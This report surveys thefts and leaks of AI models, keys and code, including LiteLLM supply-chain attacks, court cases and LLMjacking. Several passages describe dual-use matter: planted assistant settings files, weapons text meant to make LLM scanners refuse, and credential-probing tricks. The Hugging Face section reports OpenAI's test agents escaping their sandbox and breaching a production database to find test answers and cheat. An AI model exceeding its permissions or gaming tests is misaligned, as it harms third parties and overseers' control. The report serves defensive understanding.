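The evidence of a real change is stronger for extortion. ITmedia cites GTIG as saying that thefts aimed at companies' own models, AI research, code and prompts increased in the second quarter of 2026. Extortion is also discovered sooner than espionage, so investigators probably learned of these cases soon after they happened.

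Such cases could become more common even if criminals haven't begun to hunt for models. Extortionists tend to take whatever they can reach and work out afterwards what will hurt the victim most. As more companies train models and write prompts, more of this material sits on the servers that extortionists were already raiding. The healthcare case fits this explanation, because the attackers took drug research and ordinary company data along with the model. The media company's case fits it less well, because almost everything on its list of losses was AI material, though a company whose whole business is AI may have little else to steal.

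Criminals have also become better at recognising what they have stolen. FulcrumSec claimed to have taken 700,717 files from Novo Nordisk, far more than a few people could read, and it used AI agents on the data. Lawfare reports, drawing on research by the security company GuidePoint, that the group uses AI to analyse stolen data and set a price. A gang that once advertised "1.3 terabytes of company data" can now advertise private drug-discovery models. This would increase the number of reported model thefts even if no more models were being stolen.

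Companies may also have come to regard their prompts and model scripts as trade secrets, and so list them separately when they tell investigators what they lost. Previously, they might have reported them as "source code". The September cases are real, but together these effects could account for much of the apparent rise. To separate these effects, Google would have to publish how many extortion cases it examined each quarter and how many involved AI assets.

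### The November report, and the frontier laboratories

Google Threat Intelligence Group published the fourth edition on 16 November. Press coverage focused on automated attacks. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an exposed server that held stolen data and a system called exploit_agent. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack without human involvement. Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, not in AI developers.

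This affects AI assets indirectly. UNC6508 had looked for outdated copies of REDCap, and a research institution that is slow to install updates will have less time to do so if attackers can automatically turn each update into a working attack. In another case in the November edition, attackers got in through an AI tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, suspected North Korean hackers attacked cryptocurrency platforms by altering a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that starting the assistant downloaded a backdoor. The hackers were not trying to steal the model.

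The November edition also shows how quickly a negative finding can go out of date. In September GTIG said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Ten weeks later it reported exploitation without a human in the loop for the first time. Its February statement about frontier models could go out of date in the same way, since it describes only what Google had seen by then.

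No investigator is publicly known to have confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a frontier laboratory's model. Infosecurity Magazine writes that attackers' interest in the second quarter "went beyond AI labs and frontier AI companies", which implies that the laboratories were also targets, but attempts against them may have failed, as the one on OpenAI's staff did. The thefts Google describes are from organisations that are probably easier to steal from, such as a healthcare company that keeps its model near its other research data.

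The absence of a confirmed case is moderately good evidence against theft for money, because an extortionist who had stolen a famous model would have strong reason to publicize the theft. It is much weaker evidence against espionage, because a state could run the stolen weights on its own machines without disclosing that it had them.

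## Publicly known breaches and leaks of models, training data and AI code

Since 2022, the weights of at least three models that were not publicly released have appeared on the open internet. An intruder took one set, and the other two came from people who had, or probably had, permission to hold a copy. Better protection of a developer's servers does not stop a customer who already has the files from leaking them.

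### Weights on the open internet

NovelAI, which sells a service for writing stories and generating images, announced in October 2022 that someone had broken into its code repositories. The stolen files soon circulated through links on the message board 4chan. They included source code and the weights of NovelAI's image model, a version of the free model Stable Diffusion that the company had trained further. Hobbyists ran the model on their own computers and blended its weights into other models they had made. Under the grades set out earlier, this is confirmed use, which is rare for stolen weights.

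In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan. Meta said that some people had tried to get round its approval process. No sign of a break-in has emerged, and Meta was already sending copies to many outsiders, so one of them probably leaked the model. Thousands of people went on to run it. Meta lost control over who used LLaMA and for what, but it had always meant to share the weights with researchers, and that July it released the next version for commercial use as well.

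The third case is the best documented of the three because the model's owner confirmed both what leaked and how, which owners seldom do. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The copy was watermarked and had been quantised, or compressed by storing each number less precisely.

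RAND's advice to gather all copies of a model onto a few guarded systems would have helped NovelAI but could not have helped Meta or Mistral, which had chosen to give copies to outsiders. The most similar later cases are the extortion attacks on healthcare and pharmaceutical companies described in the previous section.

### Research discussions, secrets and source code

In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023, but not the public or the police. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The account relies on unnamed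 insiders. The breach is the clearest public example of the theft of ideas from staff discussions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned about.

At the end of May 2024, Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for running small AI applications. It suspected that the intruder had reached some of the passwords and API keys that application owners store there as "secrets". The company cancelled a number of access tokens and advised users to replace theirs. It did not say that anyone had used the keys.

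The ShadowRay attacks hit the computers on which companies train and run models. Ray is free software that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. It accepts commands without a password because its maker, Anyscale, expects customers to run it inside a protected network. Many customers left it open to the internet instead. The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been taking over these clusters since at least September 2023. Anyone who controlled a cluster could read the models and datasets on it, along with keys for services such as OpenAI's. The use Oligo documented best was cryptocurrency mining. The evidence therefore confirms that attackers used the victims' computing power, but shows only that they had access to the models and data.

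Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code in March 2026 when it published a misconfigured package containing about 512,000 lines of internal code, according to Trend Micro, a security company. People quickly posted copies across GitHub. Within 24 hours, criminals were offering fake "leaked Claude Code" downloads that installed an infostealer called Vidar. The group behind the downloads had been imitating other software since February and added Claude Code to its list of more than 25 brands. The leaked code lets rivals see how Anthropic built the product around its model, but the leak did not include the Claude models' weights.

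### How a poisoned package reaches a developer

Programmers rarely write all their own code, and they download free packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, and Docker Hub for ready-to-run bundles of software. A package usually depends on others, which the installer fetches automatically, so a company can be running packages that nobody there chose. Unless a programmer has "pinned" an exact version, the installer may also fetch the newest one. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package under its real name will therefore reach many machines without contacting their owners.

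To publish under the real name, the attacker needs the package's publishing token, a secret string that works like a password. Projects often keep this token on a build server, which tests each change to the code and releases new versions automatically. The server also runs outside tools, including security scanners, and a malicious tool can read the token.

The criminal group TeamPCP (UNC6780) used this chain in March 2026. It first compromised Trivy, the security company Aqua's free scanner for known software flaws. After an earlier attack at the start of the month, Aqua had replaced its passwords and keys but had not cancelled all the old ones at once. Aqua explained in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) that the attackers could have used a key that still worked to copy the new ones as Aqua issued them. On 19 March the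 attackers released a malicious version of Trivy, and four days later they hijacked tools from Checkmarx, another security company.

Security tools make good targets for this purpose because they run with wide permissions on systems that hold valuable secrets. Some of TeamPCP's other activity is harder to explain by a financial motive. Researchers at the security company Aikido found that the group had deployed a program that wiped machines in Iran.

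Attackers can also get in through packages for AI agents. In February 2026 researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, warned about "skills" for OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that some of these skills contained hidden instructions to run unauthorised code. A malicious skill can do a lot of damage because OpenClaw has extensive access to the machine it runs on. OpenClaw now has VirusTotal scan every skill submitted to its public marketplace.

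### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program switch between AI models from more than a hundred providers, so it tends to hold a customer's keys for every provider the customer uses. Its build server ran Trivy without pinning the version. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, an account by someone who worked on the response, describes how the malicious version of Trivy read LiteLLM's publishing token and sent it to the attackers. Techzine's *TeamPCP vergiftigt Python-libraries via supply chain-aanval* gives the same sequence. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* says only that the breach "appears" to follow from the one at Trivy.

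On 24 March TeamPCP used the token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly on PyPI. The malicious code was not in the project's public source code on GitHub, so a customer who checked there would have found nothing wrong. In the first version, the malware ran when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. In the second, it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

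Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* reports that the malware collected credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, private encryption keys and users' command histories. Techzine also lists keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft's Azure. The malware encrypted the data and sent it to the attackers' server, then tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster. It also left a backdoor that checked for new instructions every 50 minutes, so replacing the stolen keys was not enough. Sonatype, a company that monitors open-source packages, advised that rebuilding the machine might be the safest course.

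Luck played a large part in the discovery. Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware caused havoc on his computer. PyPI blocked the package about 45 minutes after the first malicious upload, according to HackerNoon's timeline, but the package might have stayed up longer if the malware had been less disruptive.

Even so short a period could have affected many machines. LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month, an average of about 100,000 every 45 minutes. Automated systems would have made most of those downloads, many of them downloading repeatedly or requesting an older, clean version, so the number of victims must be far smaller. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, thought at the time that the attackers had credentials from "likely thousands" of computing environments. *TeamPCP*, Gerke's report for the German technology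 site Hardwareluxx, puts the number of affected companies at almost 2,500. These estimates are compatible, but installing a malicious version does not necessarily mean losing a key, let alone a model.

The attribution is fairly strong, because TeamPCP claimed responsibility and the security company Endor Labs found that the servers and methods matched the group's earlier attacks. Mandiant also worked for numerous victims of the wider campaign. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion groups, which is evidence that the credentials were used as well as stolen. Google was more tentative about AI keys in particular, writing in its May report that the LiteLLM compromise "could lead to considerable exposure" of them.

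### LiteLLM again, October 2026

Seven months later, attackers poisoned LiteLLM a second time. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers had obtained tokens for GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and used them both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. The approval step therefore gave no protection. The poisoned version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI and as a Docker image.

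Socket, a company that checks open-source packages for malicious code, found in *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) that the malware stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI providers. Microsoft's researchers also analysed the malware. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes code that ran when Python started and then loaded more code from elsewhere, much as one of the March versions had.

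That resemblance is a weak reason to blame TeamPCP, because the group's malware has since become available as open source and Google expects others to imitate it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Showing that a particular company lost its keys requires evidence from that company's own systems, since analysis of the malware shows only what it could collect.

### What Dustmaker does

Google has given two names to TeamPCP's credential stealers. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group called the one used in the March attacks SANDCLOCK. The name Dustmaker comes from its September findings, which cover the second quarter of 2026. By then TeamPCP was attacking packages across PyPI, npm and Docker Hub. It was also publishing altered copies of the connector programs that link AI models to outside data and tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*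 (2026).

Dustmaker collects access tokens from the memory of GitHub's build servers. TeamPCP can use a project's own token to publish a poisoned version that passes automated checks of where the package came from. Tokens stolen in one attack can therefore enable the next, just as the breach at Trivy led to the one at LiteLLM.

Its second technique exploits AI coding assistants, which keep their settings in hidden project folders that developers rarely check. Dustmaker plants files in these folders or alters existing ones. According to ITmedia, a planted settings file can make the assistant run the attackers' commands even if the developer opens nothing suspicious.

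In some samples, the attackers had placed extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons above the malicious code. Google's analysts inferred from this text that the attackers probably wanted language models used in security scanners to refuse to process the file, leaving the malicious code unexamined. How often this worked is unknown.

Once inside a company, the group collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, so the people who break in may have no connection to those who later use the company's accounts. An investigator who traces the misuse of a key may find a buyer but learn nothing about the original theft.

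### Mercor: what was confirmed and what was claimed

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce and grade training material for AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At the end of March 2026, Mercor confirmed to the news site TechCrunch that it had suffered a security incident linked to LiteLLM, and said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

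Lapsus$, an extortion group, said it had about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and released a sample to support this. Mercor has confirmed the incident and the connection with LiteLLM, but not the amount of data or everything on the group's list. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ would have obtained the data. It may have got access from TeamPCP, since Google says that TeamPCP works with extortion groups, but that is an inference from TeamPCP's general practice.

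A breach at Mercor could do more harm than one at most companies of its size, because a supplier of this kind works for several competing laboratories at once. A rival could learn what a laboratory is trying to teach its next model from the tasks the laboratory orders and its instructions for grading the answers. *Wired* reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach. The pause shows that Meta took the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone obtained Meta's training methods.

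### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face and reached internal datasets and credentials. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out unusual events, flagged the attack. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it could tell that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model they ran on or who was responsible.

ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased one, with some of their usual refusals turned off. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and gained access to Hugging Face's production database, which supports its live service. Without OpenAI's admission, the incident might have been recorded as an attack by unknown criminals.

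While its investigation was still under way, OpenAI said that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test and had gone looking for them in order to cheat. Nothing in this account suggests that they were trying to acquire Hugging Face's models or sell its data.

The exposure was harmful even without a motive to steal, because Hugging Face had to treat the credentials as compromised regardless of who had reached them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach in November, alleging inadequate safeguards and misleading statements about safety, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

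### Which assets were lost, and through whom

| Case | Route | Asset | How it came to light | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Intrusion into code repositories | Weights and source code | Company announcement; files online | Confirmed use |
| OpenAI forum, early 2023 | Intrusion into messaging systems | Research discussions | Press report in July 2024 | Exfiltration, according to insiders |
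| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Leak, probably by an approved recipient | Weights | Link on 4chan | Confirmed use |
| ShadowRay, from September 2023 | Clusters left open to the internet | Computing power; keys, models and data within reach | Security company's research | Confirmed use of computing power; access to the rest |
| Mistral's "miqu", January 2024 | Leak by a customer's employee | Weights | Users recognised the model | Confirmed use |
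| Hugging Face Spaces, May 2024 | Intrusion | Customers' secrets | Company's own detection | Access, suspected |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Supplier (Trivy) | Keys and passwords | A user's computer malfunctioned | Confirmed use in the wider campaign |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Supplier (LiteLLM) | Source code and other data, allegedly | Company confirmation; extortionists' claim | Access; larger theft claimed |
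| Claude Code, March 2026 | Owner's mistake | Source code | Copies on GitHub | Public exposure, with no intruder |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Intrusion by OpenAI's test agents | Internal datasets and credentials | Company's own detection | Access |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stolen GitHub tokens | Keys and passwords | Analysis of the malware | Attempt, at least |

Keys and passwords were at risk in five of the eleven cases, more than any other asset. Weights were at risk in three, all between 2022 and 2024. Source code got out in two cases, or three if Lapsus$'s claim about Mercor is true. Training data is the hardest to count because it is unclear which data the intruders reached in the two cases most likely to involve it, Mercor and the July breach at Hugging Face.

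The five cases involving keys affected far more organisations than the other six. A leaked model has one owner, but the March version of LiteLLM may have exposed keys at thousands of companies. The evidence is better for the three leaks of model weights, though. All three are graded as confirmed use, largely because the files appeared in public and anyone could test them, so the list is probably a better guide to leaks than to espionage.

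Attackers used poisoned software from a supplier in three of the eleven cases, all in 2026: the two LiteLLM compromises and the Mercor breach. Two of these belong to a single campaign, so the three cases are weak evidence of a trend. The number of cases involving a supplier rises to five if it includes the two Hugging Face breaches, in which the supplier held credentials for others. None of the three leaks of weights involved a supplier, but two of those models leaked through people to whom the developer had given them.

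## Theft by employees: what court records show

Employees who steal a company's secrets often don't need to break in, because their jobs give them access. When the employer sues or prosecutors bring charges, the court filings reveal far more than most threat reports do. They name the victim and the suspect, and often describe which files the suspect copied, when and how. Defence lawyers can then challenge this evidence in court, whereas a security company's account of a theft from an unnamed client doesn't get that scrutiny.

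Many court documents contain only one side's account. An indictment contains accusations that prosecutors have yet to prove, and a company that sues a rival gives its own version of events in the complaint. Early rulings often decide only whether a case may continue, and a settlement usually ends the case before a judge or jury decides what happened.

### Trade-secret theft and economic espionage

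Under US law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Chip designs, source code and model weights can all qualify. A document marked "confidential" may still not be a trade secret, for instance if it describes methods that the whole industry knows.

A person commits theft of trade secrets by taking them to benefit someone other than their owner, knowing that this will harm the owner. For economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* presents this link to a state as the only difference between the two charges. The fact that a private company is Chinese does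 not by itself establish that link.

The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage. An owner can also sue for damages or a court order. It then has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not, while prosecutors must prove theirs beyond a reasonable doubt.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The most detailed public record of an AI theft is *United States v. Linwei Ding*. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. His job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the machines, the software and the models.

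The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) divides the trade secrets into seven categories. Three cover Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs): how the parts of the chip work, how Google builds the chips into larger machines, and the software that runs them. Two cover the machines and software Google built around graphics processing units (GPUs), AI chips it buys from another company. The other two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between computers. The department's original *Indictment* (2024) was more specific about the chips, listing designs for TPU versions 4 and 6. Google had not yet announced version 6 when Ding copied the files.

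None of the seven categories covers model weights. A rival with these files could save years of engineering on an AI computing system, but it would still have to get chips made, assemble the system and train its own model.

The reported size of the theft varies by source and date. In 2024, prosecutors alleged that Ding took more than 500 files, and in 2025 they raised the number to more than 1,000. After the trial, Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gave the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. The 14,000 pages are probably everything Ding copied, and the 2,000 are probably the part that prosecutors put forward as trade secrets.

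### How the copying went unnoticed

Ding uploaded files at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to his personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors said copying the text this way helped him avoid immediate detection. This was probably because the files leaving the network were new PDFs rather than the documents Google was protecting.

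Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer that paid about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent five months in China from October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company. He sent a Zhisuan chat group a document with this line about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

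Google first caught him over a different set of files, which he uploaded to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier uploads.

According to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done this after signing the statement. A signed promise to delete files is therefore weak protection unless the employer also checks what else the employee has copied.

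Google cut off Ding's access and searched his network history on about 29 December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It found the uploads he had made in 2022 and 2023, the first of them 19 months earlier. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

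### The verdict and the partial acquittal

Ding's lawyers didn't dispute that he had copied documents, but argued that they weren't trade secrets and that he had done nothing with them. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of espionage.

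An FBI official said after the verdict that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and called the case the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In June 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria refused a new trial but put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved the espionage, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft convictions stand.

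The acquittal depended on the timing of the evidence. Prosecutors had charged Ding with thefts between June 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of his interest in the Chinese government came mainly from September to December 2023, when he applied to a state-sponsored talent programme and planned to work with two state-controlled organisations. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". This didn't prove what he had intended when he copied the files. The judge also saw no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

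Prosecutors replied that the download in December 2023 was part of the same crime, so the later evidence should count. Chhabria answered that they had never made this argument to the jury. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences". Adams and Brown (2026) add in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to help a foreign government.

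The case is confirmed exfiltration by the grades used earlier, and the evidence is about as strong as public evidence gets. FBI agents found the files in Ding's account, and a jury convicted him after hearing his defence. Nobody has shown that Zhisuan built anything with the files.

### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, but that the judge said this did not fully reflect how serious the thefts were. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 and a fine. The fine is $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing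 AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

By October, Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department was appealing to have the espionage counts restored. The appeals could change what the case shows about state involvement, the theft itself, or both.

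On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Zhisuan knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. No jury has tested that finding. China's commerce ministry said that the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

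MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. Both statements could be true if the money never arrived or if MiraclePlus doesn't count its affiliate's deal as its own.

### xAI's suits against an engineer and OpenAI

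In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its Grok models. The company alleged that Li had sold about $7 million of company stock, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files to a personal system shortly before resigning. It also said he had renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying.

According to xAI, Li admitted in a meeting with the company that month that he had taken the files. If its account is accurate, the admission is strong evidence that he copied them, but it doesn't show that they reached OpenAI. Li didn't immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment on the suit. In September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor. Judges grant such orders to prevent possible harm before the two sides have fully argued the case, so the order wasn't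 a finding that Li had stolen anything.

xAI sued OpenAI itself later that September. It claimed that OpenAI had hired its staff in order to get its secrets, including source code and plans for running data centres. Besides Li, it accused another engineer of sending source code from a work laptop to a personal device, and a former finance executive of taking knowledge of its data-centre operations to OpenAI. OpenAI denied any interest in xAI's secrets, called the suit part of a campaign of harassment by Musk and said that xAI's employees were free to leave.

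In February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file a new version. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged the employees to steal or that the employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. At this stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling didn't decide whether the employees had taken anything.

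This distinction matters when counting thefts by competitors. An engineer who leaves with files may want a souvenir, a head start in the new job or something to sell, and the new employer may not know. There is less doubt about the destination in Ding's case, because he was promoting his own company.

### Other cases, in the United States and abroad

The AI data supplier Scale AI sued its rival Mercor and one of its own former employees in September 2025. Scale alleged that the employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents, including plans for dealing with customers, and tried to win one of Scale's largest customers for Mercor. Such documents wouldn't help anyone run a model. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's secrets and had offered to have the employee destroy the files.

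A guilty plea may establish little, as an older case shows. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car programme, left to found a company that Uber bought. Google's self-driving company, Waymo, accused him of downloading about 14,000 files, but he pleaded guilty to only one count, concerning an internal progress report. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he was also fined $95,000 and ordered to pay Waymo $756,499 in restitution, far more than Ding has to pay. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he began his sentence.

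Prosecutors in Taiwan and South Korea have charged employees over chip-making secrets, but a Chinese civil case comes closer to model theft. Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, had trained a model that turns people's pictures into cartoons. It sued the company behind a rival camera app, whose cartoon filter used a model with nearly the same structure and weights. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled in Douyin's favour under unfair competition law. The case didn't depend on a disloyal employee. Such a filter may run on the user's phone, where a rival could extract the model from the app without entering the developer's network.

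| Case | What the defendant took | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Ding* | Designs for chips, computing systems, networking and software | Conviction for theft; acquittal on espionage; both sides appealing |
| *xAI v. Li* | Confidential files on AI development, allegedly | Admission, according to xAI; temporary order in September 2025 |
| *xAI v. OpenAI* | Source code and data-centre plans, allegedly | Complaint dismissed in February 2026, with permission to refile |
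| *Scale AI v. Mercor* | Customer plans and other documents, allegedly | Allegation; Mercor denied any interest in the secrets |
| *United States v. Levandowski* | Internal report on self-driving cars | Guilty plea to one count; later pardon |
| Douyin's suit in Beijing | Structure and weights of a cartoon filter | Court ruled for Douyin |

No court is publicly known to have found that anyone stole the weights of a frontier model. The Beijing ruling shows that a court can compare two sets of weights when it has both. A laboratory that suspected a rival of running its stolen model would first need a court to order the rival to hand over its files, which would be difficult if the rival were abroad.

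### Which thefts never reach a court

Court records appear long after the thefts they describe. Ding copied his first file in May 2022, prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and the appeals were still open in October 2026. An employee who copied a model's weights in 2025 might not stand trial until 2029, even if the employer noticed the theft immediately.

Many disputes also end before a court decides whether the trade secrets reached the new employer. Waymo's suit against Uber went to trial in February 2018, but the companies settled within days for Uber stock worth about $245 million. Uber said it didn't believe any of Waymo's secrets had reached it. Other employers may recover the files quietly and never sue.

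Prosecutors need a named suspect they can bring to court. The hacker who copied OpenAI's staff discussions in 2023 is not publicly known to have been prosecuted. Ding might have escaped trial if he had flown to Beijing a few weeks earlier, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. He also stored Google's secrets in an account on Google's own cloud service, where investigators could find them with a warrant. An employee who photographed a screen with a private phone would have left much less evidence.

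## Stolen API keys and hijacked model access: scans, criminal markets and decoys

LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run AI models, is easier to document than most thefts of AI assets because it adds to the owner's bill. An employee who photographs a screen, by contrast, may leave no trace. The evidence is still fragmentary, and hardly anyone has traced a single key from the leak to the resulting bill. Scans of public code count exposed keys, criminal markets show what access sells for, incident responders see the bills, and decoys record who tries to gain access.

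### The 2024 attack behind the name

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an intruder who broke into a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and copied the cloud credentials stored there. The credentials gave the intruder access to an account with a cloud provider that rents out AI models, including Anthropic's Claude.

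The intruder then had to find out which AI services the credentials could access. A script could check them against ten services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft's Azure, without sending a real question to any model. On Amazon's cloud, the test was a request with a deliberately invalid maximum answer length of minus one token. If the account had no access to the model, Amazon returned an access-denied error. An error about the length meant that the credentials worked and the owner had enabled the model.

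The script also checked whether the account logged prompts and answers. Amazon's standard activity log shows that somebody called a model but not what they asked, and customers have to turn on the fuller log themselves. The thieves seem to have wanted accounts without it. Brucato found signs that they were using OAI Reverse Proxy, a free program that forwards users' requests under a pool of keys, so users never see the keys. Its makers say it will not use an Amazon key with logging turned on. Brucato inferred from the proxy that the thieves meant to sell access, which is plausible, though he did not document a sale.

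Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, a follow-up published that September, reported a tenfold increase in model requests during July 2024. The figure covers only the attacks Sysdig could observe. Most of the early users' prompts were for role-playing rather than for help with hacking, according to CyberInsider, and many attacks came from countries under sanctions, such as Russia, where the big American companies restrict access to their models.

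### Keys left in public code

Thieves can sometimes get API keys without breaking in, because programmers paste keys into their code to get it working, forget about them and publish the code. GitGuardian, a French company that sells software to detect such leaks, scans public posts on GitHub. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted almost 29 million new secrets in 2025, a third more than the year before. About 1.28 million of them belonged to AI services, an increase of 81%. That category includes keys for models such as GPT and Claude, and for the databases and other tools that programmers build around them.

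Many exposed keys no longer work, or never did. GitGuardian looked separately at settings files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. It found about 24,000 different secrets and confirmed that about 2,100, or roughly one in eleven, were valid. But keys that do work tend to stay valid. Nearly two-thirds of the secrets of all kinds that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in 2026.

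In November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz studied a narrower sample, the companies on *Forbes* magazine's list of 50 leading private AI firms. It found that 65% of them had leaked secrets on GitHub, and it checked that the secrets were real. Wiz searched places that ordinary scans skip, such as old versions of files, deleted copies of projects and employees' personal pages, so its figure is higher than a routine scan would give. A determined thief can search the same places. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the companies or got no reply.

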